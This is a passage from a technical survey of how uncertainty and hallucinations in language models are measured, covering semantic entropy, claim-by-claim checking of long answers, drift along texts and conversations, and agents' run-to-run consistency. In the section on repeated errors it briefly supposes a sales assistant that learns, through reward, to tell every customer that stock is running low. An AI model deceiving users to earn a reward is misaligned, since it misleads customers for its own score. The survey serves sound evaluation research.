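McCabe and colleagues did include those measures when they ranked 11 scores by how well they separated wrong answers from right ones. Every score based on repeated sampling used ten responses. The researchers compared AUROCs for each model and question set and calculated a 95% confidence interval for each score's overall rank.

| Score | Range of plausible ranks |
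|---|---|
| U (Lin and colleagues) | 1–3 |
| Kernel language entropy | 1–3 |
| Hybrid estimate of the number of meanings | 1–4 |
| Naive entropy | 3–4 |
| Hybrid estimate of semantic entropy | 4–5 |
| Semantic nearest neighbour entropy, based on word overlap between responses | 6 |
| Standard and discrete semantic entropy, Chao–Shen, number of clusters, Good–Turing number of meanings | 7–11 |

Naive entropy ranked above standard semantic entropy, the reverse of what Farquhar and colleagues found. Ties may explain part of this, as they may for the single-response measures discussed earlier. Clustering may also have contributed, because the NLI model's input did not include the questions.

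Chao–Shen estimated entropy more accurately than simple counting but was not clearly better at finding errors. The reason may be that entropy measures how widely a model's answers vary, not how likely its main answer is to be wrong. In the earlier table, counting gives a higher score to a five-to-five split (0.69) than to a split of eight, one and one (0.64). The Chao–Shen correction reverses that order, leaving the five-to-five split at 0.69 and raising the other to 1.00. Yet if the meanings conflict, at least half the responses in the five-to-five split must be wrong, while the eight matching responses in the other may well be right.

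A variant of *SENECA* did better, ranking third by AUROC among the methods McCabe and Huang compared. Only one other entropy-based method ranked higher.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared directional concentration only with semantic entropy. On text questions, semantic entropy had the higher AUROC in six of nine tests and averaged 0.69, compared with 0.66 for directional concentration. With 300 questions per test, most of the differences were within the margin of error. The researchers marked an answer as correct if its word-overlap score with the reference answer exceeded 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, so some wrong answers probably passed. On the science questions with images, directional concentration had the higher AUROC for both models, with 0.67 to 0.51 for one and 0.56 to 0.52 for the other.

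Discrete semantic entropy is still a reasonable choice for a first measurement because a reader can check it by hand. The tester should report the split alongside the score, since 0.90 alone doesn't show that the responses divided six, three and one. Saving the NLI model's probabilities for every pair of responses also lets the tester calculate U and kernel language entropy later without generating more responses.

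## Checking long responses claim by claim

Two biographies of the same person can both be true but share few facts, for example if one covers her family and schooling and the other covers her research. Two-way entailment would put them in different clusters even though they don't conflict. A single score for the whole text also wouldn't show which sentence to check. Testers therefore divide a long response into sentences or claims (single checkable statements) and score each one separately.

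### Why whole-text scores break down

In *LUQ*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested how well different uncertainty scores predict the accuracy of long answers. Six models wrote biographies of 500 people, and an automatic checker called FActScore (Min and colleagues, 2023) compared the facts with Wikipedia. The researchers calculated the correlation between each uncertainty score and the share of correct facts, where −1 is ideal and 0 means no relationship.

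For three open models, the number of meaning clusters had a correlation of only −0.20 to −0.26, compared with −0.51 to −0.59 for semantic entropy and −0.72 to −0.78 for the paper's own sentence-by-sentence method. Zhang and colleagues also note that similarity-based scores have the opposite problem to strict entailment, because long texts on the same subject all look alike.

Regenerating one sentence at a time doesn't solve the problem. A tester could give the model the biography up to a certain point, generate the next sentence several times and calculate the semantic entropy of the results. But Farquhar and colleagues found that the new sentences often cover different subjects, such as family in one and profession in another. The entropy is then high because the model could present the facts in several orders, even if there is no uncertainty about the facts.

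Two procedures avoid this. A tester can look for each claim in other complete responses, or ask the model new questions about each claim.

### Looking for each claim in other responses

1. Generate the response to be checked, then several more to the same prompt at a higher temperature.
2. Split the response to be checked into sentences or claims.
3. Compare each claim with the full text of every other response, and record whether that text supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. An NLI model or a language model can make the decision.
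4. Score each claim, for example by the share of responses that support it.
5. Average the claim scores if the response needs a score of its own.

Entailment here has to hold in only one direction, from the full response to the claim, so additional facts in the other responses do not count against the claim.

Suppose a model generates this biography of an invented scientist: "Ada Renwick was a botanist. She was born in 1871 and taught in Aberdeen." The tester splits it into three claims and compares each one with ten other biographies from the same model.

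| Claim | Support | Contradict | Silent | Share that support | Share that support, without silent biographies | Share that don't contradict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renwick was a botanist | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Renwick was born in 1871 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Renwick taught in Aberdeen | 4 | 0 | 6 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Whole response (average) | | | | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

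The birth year is the weakest claim in all three columns, because six biographies give a different year. The score for Aberdeen depends on how the tester counts the six biographies that don't say where she taught. That choice also changes the score of the whole response from 0.57 to 0.80.

Scoring by sentence would give less information. The second sentence contains both the year and the city, so another biography must include both to support it. If just one of the ten does, the sentence scores 0.10, and the tester can't tell which half is doubtful.

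### SelfCheckGPT and its five comparisons

In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) applied this procedure sentence by sentence. They had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and generated 20 more versions of each at temperature 1. Annotators labelled the 1,908 sentences in the main passages and found 40% entirely wrong, 33% partly wrong and 27% accurate. Two people labelled 201 of the sentences. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.60 for all three labels and 0.75 when the two wrong labels were merged, where 1 is perfect agreement.

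The researchers tried five ways of comparing a sentence with the 20 samples:

| Method | What it measures | Finding wrong sentences | Correlation with human scores for whole passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | Similarity to the closest sentence in each sample, based on word embeddings | 82.0 | 0.58 |
| Question answering | Whether multiple-choice questions about the sentence get the same answers from the samples | 84.3 | 0.61 |
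| Word counts | How rare the sentence's least common word is in the samples | 85.6 | 0.65 |
| NLI | Average probability that a sample contradicts the sentence | 92.5 | 0.74 |
| Prompting | Whether ChatGPT judges that each sample supports the sentence | 93.4 | 0.78 |

The third column gives the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the average share of flagged sentences that are wrong as the tester flags more and more of them. Random flagging would score 73.0, since 73% of the sentences were wrong. Flagging sentences by their lowest token probability scored 87.5.

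With so many errors, high scores were easy to reach. Manakul and colleagues also ran a harder test that left out wholly invented passages and looked only for entirely wrong sentences. Prompting then scored 53.2, NLI 45.2 and guessing 29.7. Prompting's score rose to 65.3 when ChatGPT compared the sentences with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article instead of the samples. In the easier test, the same change made almost no difference. Samples from the model are therefore a poorer substitute for a reference text when errors are scattered among true statements, as is more common with newer models.

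Twenty samples were more than the method needed. With only four, the correlation for prompting fell from 0.78 to 0.76.

### LUQ and graph-based scores

SelfCheckGPT scores one response against the others. LUQ, by Zhang and colleagues, scores each response against the others and averages the results, so its score describes the model's uncertainty about the question.

For each sentence, LUQ drops the NLI model's neutral option and divides the probability of entailment by the sum of the probabilities of entailment and contradiction. The paper uses entailment rather than contradiction because a text that doesn't contradict a sentence may be irrelevant to it. Without the neutral option, however, the two probabilities add up to 1, so measuring one is equivalent to measuring the other. SelfCheckGPT's NLI version uses the same calculation, which helps explain why the results are close. Across the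 six models, LUQ's correlation with accuracy was between 0.01 and 0.07 stronger.

LUQ was least effective for GPT-4, with a correlation of −0.60, compared with −0.85 for Gemini 1.0 Pro. GPT-4 made fewer errors and declined to write 13% of the biographies, so both accuracy and uncertainty varied less across the biographies it did write.

Two variants improved on the original LUQ. LUQ-Atomic first uses ChatGPT to split each response into claims. Because NLI models can have trouble with long inputs, LUQ-Pair compares each sentence with the sentences in the other response one at a time and keeps the best match.

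Graph-based scores, which Jiang and colleagues proposed in 2024, also use claims. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach. A program splits all the responses into claims, combines them into one list without duplicates and links each claim to every response that entails it. The number of links a claim has is the number of responses that support it. Other measures also use the rest of the network. Closeness centrality, for example, is high if few steps separate a claim from all the other claims and responses. "Renwick taught in Aberdeen" is one step from the four biographies that support it and at least three from the other six. Its closeness is higher if those four biographies also contain most of the other claims than if they contain little else.

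### Asking new questions about each claim

The procedure of Farquhar and colleagues makes the model address each claim directly:

1. Have a language model list the factual claims in the response.
2. For each claim, have a language model write questions that the claim could answer. The researchers ran a prompt for three questions twice, giving six per claim.
3. Put each question to the original model three times. The prompt includes the text that came before the claim and asks for as few words as possible.
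4. For each question, group the three new answers and the original claim by meaning, and calculate discrete semantic entropy.
5. Average the entropies of all the questions about a claim.

Including the original claim helps detect when the model has interpreted a question in an unintended way, because the new answers may then agree with each other but not with the claim.

With two questions about Renwick's birth year, the calculation could look like this:

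| Question | New answers | Split, including the original claim | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| In which year was Renwick born? | 1871, 1874, 1869 | 2, 1, 1 | 1.04 |
| In which decade was Renwick born? | 1870s, 1870s, 1860s | 3, 1 | 0.56 |

The claim's score is the average, 0.80 nats. The less precise question lowers it, although the model is no more certain about the year.

For the Aberdeen claim, the tester could ask, "Where did Renwick teach?" If all three answers are "Aberdeen", the entropy is 0, and the six biographies that left out the city no longer matter. However, the method needs many more queries. With six questions per claim, the short Renwick biography would take 60 queries, plus one to split it into claims.

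Farquhar and colleagues tested the procedure on biographies GPT-4 wrote of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. The researchers checked the biographies' 150 claims by hand and marked 45 as wrong. GPT-4 often declined to answer the new questions, so the program gave a question the maximum uncertainty if more than half of its answers included a phrase such as "not available" or "unknown".

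Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than two alternatives. One asked GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true, and the other showed GPT-4 the regenerated answers before asking. The second alternative did slightly better once the tester discarded more than 20% of the claims, starting with the most doubtful. The test was small, and it did not include a method that looks for each claim in other complete biographies.

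### Comparing the methods on the same responses

Bouchard and colleagues made that comparison using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Maverick. The prompts asked for 500 biographies and for facts about 400 other subjects (chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains). For each prompt, each model generated one response to be checked and ten others. The biographies had about five sentences and 23 claims each.

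Gemini 2.5 Flash split the responses into claims, wrote the questions and marked whether the subject's Wikipedia article supported each claim or sentence. The researchers tested several versions of each method, and the table shows the AUROC of each method's best version, averaged here over the five models.

| Unit | Method | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Support in other responses | 0.768 | 0.687 |
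| Claim | Graph-based | 0.773 | 0.685 |
| Claim | New questions | 0.635 | 0.572 |
| Sentence | Support in other responses | 0.687 | 0.617 |
| Sentence | Best-matching sentence | 0.645 | 0.615 |
| Sentence | New questions | 0.670 | 0.586 |

Graph-based scores beat simple support in eight of the ten combinations of model and question set, but never by more than 0.009. There were five graph-based versions to choose from and only three of simple support, which alone could explain such small differences. Graph-based scores also need extra queries to split all the samples into claims and merge the lists. Bouchard and colleagues therefore recommend simple support as the default and say that five samples are usually enough. Going from one sample to three raised the AUROC by 0.05 to 0.07, while going beyond five typically added less than 0.01.

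Checking claims scored 0.07 to 0.08 higher than checking sentences when the method measured support in other responses. The two tasks differ slightly, though, because a sentence with four true facts and one false one counts as wrong. The models were therefore right on 65% to 79% of claims but only 35% to 58% of sentences.

To score whole responses, the researchers averaged the claim scores and compared the results with the share of correct claims. For biographies, the correlation averaged 0.67 for simple support, compared with 0.37 for semantic entropy calculated on the whole text. For science and geography, the two correlations were 0.27 and 0.05. A claim score that finds individual errors well may therefore be a poor guide to which responses are most accurate.

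Averaging the claim scores generally worked better than using the lowest one, which reduced the correlations by 0.10 to 0.17. The lowest score may still be useful where a single false claim could do serious harm. Using it would give the Renwick biography a score of 0.30 instead of 0.57.

The researchers also removed the more doubtful half of the claims, those with lower scores, from Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies. This raised the share of correct claims from 72% to about 90%.

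The poor results for new questions seem to conflict with those of Farquhar and colleagues, but the tests differed in several ways. Bouchard and colleagues used one question per claim instead of six, and their claims were much smaller, with about one for every four words of a biography compared with about one for every ten in the earlier test. One test used human judgement to decide which claims were correct, and the other used Wikipedia articles. Liang and colleagues warn that papers often compare results obtained with different definitions of a correct answer.

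### How to count silence

If other responses don't mention a claim, the model may have invented it, or it may be a true detail that most biographies leave out. The methods treat such claims differently, sometimes in ways a tester might not expect.

SelfCheckGPT's prompting version uses a prompt to check whether a sample supports the sentence, and accepts only yes or no as an answer. A sample that doesn't mention the subject should get a "no", the same answer as one that contradicts the sentence. In the Renwick example, this gives Aberdeen an inconsistency score of 0.6, although no biography places Renwick anywhere else.

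LUQ drops the neutral option, but a sample that is silent on the claim still contributes a score, which depends on two very small probabilities. If the NLI model gives 2% to entailment, 1% to contradiction and 97% to neutral, the support score is 0.02/0.03, or 0.67. If it gives 1% to entailment and 4% to contradiction, the score is 0.20. Both samples are silent, but the first appears to support the claim and the second to oppose it. The column in the Renwick table that leaves out silent biographies avoids this problem because it is based on definite verdicts.

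Bouchard and colleagues compared three versions of the support score for claims. The plain entailment probability, which is near 0 when a sample doesn't mention the claim, had an average AUROC of 0.73 over the ten combinations. The average was 0.70 when they dropped the neutral option and 0.66 when they counted every sample that didn't contradict the claim as agreement. In these tests, then, a claim's absence from a sample was a useful sign that the claim might be false.

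The marking method may exaggerate the benefit of using entailment, which penalises claims that the other responses don't mention. The grader had to mark a claim as wrong if the Wikipedia article didn't contain it, even if it was true. An obscure but true detail is likely to be missing from both the article and the other responses, so flagging it would count as catching an error. The advantage of entailment over non-contradiction was smaller for science and geography (0.05) than for biographies (0.08). This fits the explanation, because the researchers had chosen science and geography subjects with long articles, which should omit fewer true details, but the two sets also differ in other ways.

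Counting omissions as agreement worked better for scoring whole responses about science and geography, with an average correlation of 0.43 instead of 0.27. A short text could include many different facts about a mountain or a chemical element, so leaving one out may be weak evidence of inaccuracy.

A tester can avoid committing to one rule by recording support, contradiction and silence separately. Claims that other responses contradict need checking first. The tester can ask the model new questions about claims that most responses don't mention, which takes fewer queries than asking about every claim.

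### Errors in splitting the text

Splitting a response into claims badly can change its meaning. If "Renwick may have discovered the fern" becomes "Renwick discovered the fern", the tester is checking a stronger statement than the model made. If "the first woman to teach botany in Aberdeen" becomes "the first woman to teach", the new claim is absurd, and a low score for it would not show that the original was wrong.

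Splitting a response into claims can also count one fact several times. The prompt that Bouchard and colleagues used includes an example about the astronaut Michael Collins, which lists as separate claims that he was the Command Module Pilot, that he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11, and that he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969. If a response named the wrong mission, that single mistake would make two of the three claims false and lower the response's average.

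Pronouns are another risk. Suppose a biography mentions Renwick's sister, and one of the extracted claims is "She won a medal in 1902." A judge who sees only this claim and another biography can't tell whether "she" is Renwick or her sister. The prompt should ask for the person's name in every claim, and the tester should search the output for any remaining "he", "she" or "it".

Two of the researchers checked 410 claims from 15 responses by hand. Only one claim misrepresented its response, and the lists left out only three claims, but 13 claims needed context to make sense. Farquhar and colleagues agreed with all the splits in the biographies from their own study. Both checks used short factual texts, so they don't show how well splitting works on legal arguments or medical advice, where conditions and exceptions matter more.

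### Errors in writing the questions

According to Farquhar and colleagues, writing the questions is the main source of error in their procedure. They ran the prompt twice because some questions miss an obvious part of the claim.

Very small claims are harder to turn into good questions. Bouchard and colleagues give the example "Katherine Ryan was an actor." The question "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several correct answers, since she is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer. The model could give a different true answer each time, which would make the claim look doubtful. The question "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" contains the answer, so a model that tends to answer yes would give consistent answers whether or not the claim was true.

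The full sentence lists all five professions, which allows a better question, "What professions did Katherine Ryan hold?", whose only correct answer is the complete list. This helps explain why the question method performed better with sentences than with claims, even though errors in sentences are generally harder to detect.

The tester can find questions that give away the answer by replacing the person's name with an invented one and asking again. If the model still answers "yes" or "Aberdeen", the wording has probably suggested the answer. The tester should also read the text in the prompt, because an earlier sentence may already state the fact. In either case, the new answers can agree even if the model has no knowledge of the person.

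## Measuring drift along a text, a conversation or an agent's run

Checking a long response claim by claim shows which statements are wrong. It also helps to look at where the errors fall, because errors that are concentrated near the end need a different remedy from errors scattered throughout. The position of errors also matters when a model works over several steps, as in a long conversation.

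### The semantic drift score

Spataru and colleagues measure how cleanly a text divides into a correct first part and an incorrect second part. The tester splits the text into claims and marks each one right or wrong against a reference such as Wikipedia. For every point where the text could be cut in two, the tester then calculates:

score(k) = ½ × (share of the first k facts that are right + share of the remaining facts that are wrong)

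The semantic drift score is the highest of these values, and the cut that produces it is the drift point. If all the correct facts come first, the score is 1.

Suppose a text contains seven facts, which are right, right, right, wrong, right, wrong and wrong:

| Cut after fact | Right before the cut | Wrong after the cut | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/1 | 3/6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2/2 | 3/5 | 0.80 |
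| 3 | 3/3 | 3/4 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 4/5 | 2/2 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 4/6 | 1/1 | 0.83 |

The score is 0.90 and the drift point comes after the fifth fact. The tester can require a minimum number of facts on each side of the cut. With a minimum of three, only the cuts after facts 3 and 4 remain, so the score falls to 0.88 and the drift point moves to just after the third fact.

Spataru and colleagues expect a score of about 0.5 if right and wrong facts come in no particular order. But the score uses the cut that gives the highest value, so a random order often scores above 0.5. Four right and three wrong facts can come in 35 orders, and their average score is 0.73. Five of those orders score at least 0.90, including one that begins with a wrong fact.

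Longer texts have a similar problem if there is no minimum. A biography with 21 right facts and 26 wrong ones scores at least 0.78 whenever its first fact is right. The Llama 2 70B biographies described at the start averaged close to those numbers of right and wrong facts, and their mean drift score was also 0.78, so that mean is weak evidence of drift.

Two further checks are more convincing. With at least three facts required on each side, 45% of the biographies still scored above 0.75. The researchers also shuffled the verdicts for each high-scoring biography 1,000 times and recalculated the score. On average, fewer than 2% of the shuffles scored as high as the original order (the paper's appendix gives 0.02%). Anyone who uses the score should run the same shuffling test, especially on short texts.

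### Stopping early or choosing better sentences

If correct facts tend to come first, ending a text sooner should make it more accurate, but it is hard to know when to stop without a reference to check the facts against. Token entropy and sentence probability correlated little with the accuracy of individual sentences. The similarity-based version of SelfCheckGPT did better, with a correlation of −0.41 between inconsistency and accuracy.

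To decide where to end a generated biography, Spataru and colleagues generated three more and used them to score each sentence for inconsistency. They ended the text before the score rose too far above the opening sentence's score. In another method, they generated five versions of each sentence and kept the one most similar to the other biographies.

| Method | Facts per biography | Share correct | Correct facts per biography |
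|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 44 | 45% | 20 |
| Stop at the true drift point | 10 | 82% | 8 |
| Stop when the end-of-text token is among the five most probable | 14 | 58% | 8 |
| Stop when inconsistency rises by more than 50% | 13 | 68% | 9 |
| Choose among five versions of each sentence | 40 | 53% | 21 |
| Choose among versions and stop at a 50% rise | 17 | 67% | 12 |

The true drift point is only a benchmark, because finding it requires verdicts on all the facts. The 50% rule removed 82% of the wrong facts but also more than half of the correct ones. That may be a good trade for medical information, where a false statement can do more harm than a missing one. Choosing among sentences was the only method that increased the number of correct facts, but the increase was slight and the method required far more computing.

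The rule uses a relative rise because a fixed limit can delete entire texts. When the researchers instead stopped at the first sentence with an inconsistency score above 0.5, 272 of the 500 biographies ended up with no facts. Biographies of little-known people tended to have the highest scores in their opening sentence.

They also tried to reduce drift by letting the model ask questions of Atlas, a smaller model that looks up information before answering. With one question per biography, the share of correct facts was 44%, about the same as before. With unlimited questions it rose to 54%, but the biographies shrank to 19 facts. Stopping early gave biographies of similar length with accuracy about ten points higher than unlimited questions did. The model asked unnecessary questions, failed to handle wrong answers from Atlas and sometimes began writing about the questions themselves. It had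 learned to ask them from short examples in the prompt, so the result is weak evidence about models trained to use search tools.

### Late errors in summaries

A model writing a biography from memory may run out of facts. Summaries are a better test of whether position matters, because the source document supplies the facts. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) asked four models to summarise Wikipedia articles of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The models' long summaries were up to about 30% as long as the article. An entailment model scored how well the article supported each claim, and the researchers averaged the scores within each fifth of a summary.

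Their measure of drift, called sensitivity, is the average score of the first four parts minus the score of the last. In one test, the parts of Llama 3.1 8B's summaries scored 0.74, 0.75, 0.75, 0.73 and 0.64, giving a sensitivity of 0.10. Llama, Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o mini all had positive sensitivity at every article length. The paper prints the same figures under Llama in one table and GPT-4o mini in another, so their exact values are uncertain, but both sets show a decline. Mistral 7B's long summaries, however, were about as accurate at the end as elsewhere.

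*Investigating Factuality in Long-Form Text Generation* (Tu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) also found more unsupported claims in later sentences of text from models including GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus. When the models judged their own claims, unsupported claims could increase even when those judgements barely changed. A tester who relies on these judgements could therefore miss the increase.

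### Position or difficulty

Biographies usually begin with general facts, such as nationality and profession, and move on to details that are harder to know. This could explain much of the drift that Spataru and colleagues found. The model often gave a few correct generic facts, then invented the rest. The drift point often came within the first five facts, which seems too early for the model to have lost track of a long text. The researchers suggest loss of context, ambiguity and digression as possible causes, but do not test these explanations.

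The evidence for an effect of position is stronger in summaries. Yang and colleagues compared Llama's summaries of news articles with summaries written by people. Support for the human summaries dipped in the middle and recovered, while support for Llama's fell below 0.6 at the end. Support therefore does not have to decline toward the end of a summary, although Llama may have ended with more difficult material than the people did.

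Yang and colleagues suggest that a model relies more on its own earlier text as a summary grows. They examined attention weights, which determine how much each token contributes to the model's calculations at another token. In Llama, the average weight for the last sentence of a summary was nearly four times that for the first or middle sentence, while in Mistral the three weights were similar. This fits their explanation, but the evidence is correlational and comes mainly from two models.

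Summarising an article in separate chunks and then merging the results reduced Llama's sensitivity from 0.10 to 0.02. AdaCAD, which adjusts token probabilities to favour the source, raised it to 0.16 because it improved the earlier parts and left the last unchanged at 0.64. A tester should therefore report the score of every part as well as the difference.

To separate the effects of position and difficulty, a tester could have the model present the same topics in a different order. Difficulty is the more likely cause if the errors move with the topics, and position is more likely if they stay at the end.

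### Conversations with several turns

In a conversation, an early mistake can affect every later reply. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 instructions, for tasks such as programming, school mathematics and summarisation, into small pieces of information. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. For comparison, the models also received each task in a single message, either as the original instruction or as a list of all the pieces.

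The researchers tested 15 models and ran each version of every task ten times at temperature 1. They calculated three figures from the ten scores, which ranged from 0 to 100:

- Average performance is the mean.
- Aptitude is the 90th percentile, an estimate of how well the model does in its best runs.
- Unreliability is the 90th percentile minus the 10th, or the gap between good and bad runs.

Average performance was 39% lower in conversations than with the original instruction. It fell by only 5% when one message listed all the pieces of the instruction, so the rewording explains little of the drop. In conversations, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%, and Laban and colleagues conclude that models mainly become less reliable rather than less able.

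That conclusion depends partly on how percentiles behave. Four of the six tasks allow only success or failure, scored as 100 or 0. With the usual method of interpolating percentiles, ten runs give these figures:

| Successful runs | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 9 | 90 | 100 | 10 |
| 8 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

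A model that succeeds twice has the same aptitude and unreliability as one that succeeds eight times. A large fall in the success rate can therefore appear entirely as unreliability, so a tester should also report the number of successful runs.

The drop in average performance doesn't have this problem. It may understate the effect, because models could make several attempts in a conversation, which ended as soon as one was correct. According to the paper, models often guessed missing details, proposed a full solution too soon and then relied on it after the user had supplied new information. The effect appeared in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini even in conversations of only two turns.

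Performance did not fall when the simulated user supplied a document for translation two sentences at a time, so the number of turns alone does not cause the decline. The model could translate each new pair of sentences without revising earlier work, whereas a new condition in a programming task could change the whole solution.

Lowering the temperature to 0 reduced GPT-4o's unreliability from 18 to 3 points when it received the full instruction. In conversations, its unreliability remained at about 30 points even when the simulated user's temperature was also 0. Small variations still occur at temperature 0 and can build up over several turns, because they also affect what the user says next.

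If a tester keeps the first five turns of a conversation fixed and generates the sixth reply ten times, all ten replies may agree on a solution that rests on the same mistake in those turns. Running the entire conversation ten times can reveal that mistake. Keeping the turns fixed is still useful for testing whether the sixth reply is stable given those turns.

### Text that a model repeatedly rewrites

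Repeated translation or rewriting can change a text gradually, without any one step looking like a serious error. Suppose the original says a drug "may reduce" pain, and successive rewrites change this to "can reduce", then "reduces", then "relieves". A check that tolerates small differences might accept each step, although the last version makes a much stronger claim than the original.

The tester should therefore compare every version with the original as well as with the version before it. The tester can measure the share of the original's claims that the new version still supports, and the share of the new version's claims that the original does not support. Omissions lower the first share, additions raise the second, and changed claims do both.

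Small losses also accumulate. If each rewrite has a 97% chance of preserving a claim, independently of earlier rewrites, the claim has a 74% chance of surviving ten rewrites. Running the whole sequence several times shows whether the same claims disappear each time or the losses vary with the random seed.

### Comparing several runs of an agent

An agent is a language model that takes actions, such as searching the web or running code, before it finishes a task. Comparing only the final messages from an agent's runs can miss important differences. For example, several runs of a flight-booking agent might all end with "Your flight is booked", even if they booked different flights.

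*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) compares the actions as well. Suppose one run searches, reads a page, calculates and replies. Its similarity to two other runs would be:

| Other run | Same first action | Shared types of action | Similarity of frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, calculate, read, reply | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ask the user, search, reply | 0 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

The third column divides the number of action types found in both runs by the number found in either. The fourth is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two sets of frequencies. Neither measure depends on order, so the paper adds a fourth comparison that does. All of these measures use only the type of action, so two runs that book different flights with the same tool can match perfectly, and two good solutions that use different tools can look inconsistent.

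Agents with the same success rate can differ in how consistently they solve a given task. Suppose one agent always solves half of its tasks and never solves the others, while a second has a 50% chance on every task. Both succeed half the time, but on a randomly chosen task, the first has a 50% chance of succeeding three times in a row and the second has a 12.5% chance. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates variation between tasks from variation between runs of the same task, which requires several runs of each task.

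### Predicting an agent's failure

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent's stated confidence predicts failure. At every step, the agent stated its confidence in the current action and forecast the probability that it would complete the task. The study compared this forecast with the product of all the step confidences so far and with a simple model that used only the step number.

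The tasks were questions from HotpotQA, limited to six steps, and simulated household chores from ALFWorld, limited to 50 steps. The table gives the AUROC, this time for ranking steps from successful runs above steps from failed ones.

| Model and task | Stated forecast | Product of step confidences | Step number alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, questions | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, chores | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
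| Llama 3.1 8B, chores | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

On the chores, the step number predicted success better than the agent's stated confidence, because successful runs finished early while failing ones continued towards the limit. Llama's forecasts were worse than guessing, since they tended to be higher in failed runs. On the questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro's forecasts ranked runs better than the step number did, so the usefulness of stated confidence depends on the model and task.

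Lin and colleagues warn that a score that accumulates over a run can seem to predict failure only because failed runs are longer. They recommend comparing any new score with one based on the step number and leaving out the run's final length, which is unknown while the agent is still working.

The forecasts also drifted. During the first ten steps of the household tasks, Qwen's average forecast was 12 percentage points below its actual success rate. During the last ten, it was 42 points too high for the runs still going. Averaging over all steps partly cancels these errors. Llama was overconfident throughout, by 30 points early on and 83 points at the end.

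Confidence in individual steps did not reveal the first mistake either. The researchers counted a household action as correct if it did not lengthen the remaining plan calculated by an expert program. In runs with an error, the first error came about a third of the way through for Qwen and a fifth of the way through for Llama. Each model's average stated confidence in that action was about 85%. Of these runs, 10% succeeded for Qwen and 8% for Llama.

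Multiplying step probabilities is also unreliable, even when each one is accurate, because errors tend to occur together. For Qwen, multiplying the average accuracy of each of the first 20 steps gave a 49% chance of completing them without error, but 62% of runs did so.

Lin and colleagues did not test agreement between runs, but other work has evaluated agents with measures designed for single answers. *Last Step Matters* (2026), whose measures include discrete semantic entropy, concludes that early uncertainty cannot predict failure in long runs. In *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026), a classifier using 14 uncertainty measures reached an AUROC of 0.73 for a Gemma agent and 0.71 for a Qwen agent. The classifier used completed runs, so those figures don't show how early it could have raised an alarm. False alarms can also make results worse, since intervening at a random step in successful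 runs lowered their scores.

Averaging uncertainty over all of an agent's text can hide the difference between successful and failed runs. *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026) examined 250 successful and 250 failed runs of coding agents. Token entropy was high while the agent reasoned and dropped sharply when it began to write an action. The difference between successful and failed runs also had opposite signs in reasoning and actions, so a tester should score the two separately.

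## When agreement is wrong and disagreement is harmless

An agreement score can mislead a tester. A model may get a high score by giving the same false answer every time, or a low score by giving several different answers that are all acceptable.

### Errors that a model repeats

Farquhar and colleagues distinguish confabulations from false answers with three other causes. A model may have learned a common misconception from its training data, such as the claim that people use only 10% of their brains. It may have a systematic fault in its reasoning, such as always counting both the first and the last day when working out the time between two dates. Or it may "lie" in pursuit of a reward. For example, a sales assistant rewarded in training for completed orders might learn to tell every customer that stock is running low. In all three cases, a new random seed is unlikely to change the answer.

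Liang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a mathematics question for Qwen2.5 0.5B, a very small model. The sampled answers agreed on a wrong result, so the entropy over meanings was low, but the model's internal state was close to a direction the researchers associate with uncertainty. One example can't show how often this happens, but it suggests that internal states may contain signs of uncertainty that are missing from the text.

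### How common repeated errors are

Suppose a model answers each of 100 questions several times. Its responses agree on 80 questions, including 8 where the answer is wrong, and disagree on the other 20, including 12 where the main answer is wrong. Then 10% of the agreed answers are wrong, and these 8 make up 40% of all the wrong answers. The first figure is useful to a user deciding how far to trust agreement, and the second to a tester who wants to know how many errors the score will miss.

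*Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some sets of questions, nearly half of the answers a model repeated with the same meaning were wrong. In *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues measured how often the responses behind a hallucinated answer all fell into one cluster. They used seven sets of tasks, usually with ten responses per question. The share ranged from 39% for ambiguous questions to 99% for summaries of invented financial texts.

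The 99% figure probably overstates the problem. The researchers clustered responses by the similarity of their embeddings, and summaries of the same text will have similar embeddings even if they give different figures. A graded entropy based on the same similarities raised the AUROC for GPT-5.4's summaries from 0.49 to 0.75, so the clustering had missed real differences. But for GPT-4.1 mini, the graded score was no better than guessing.

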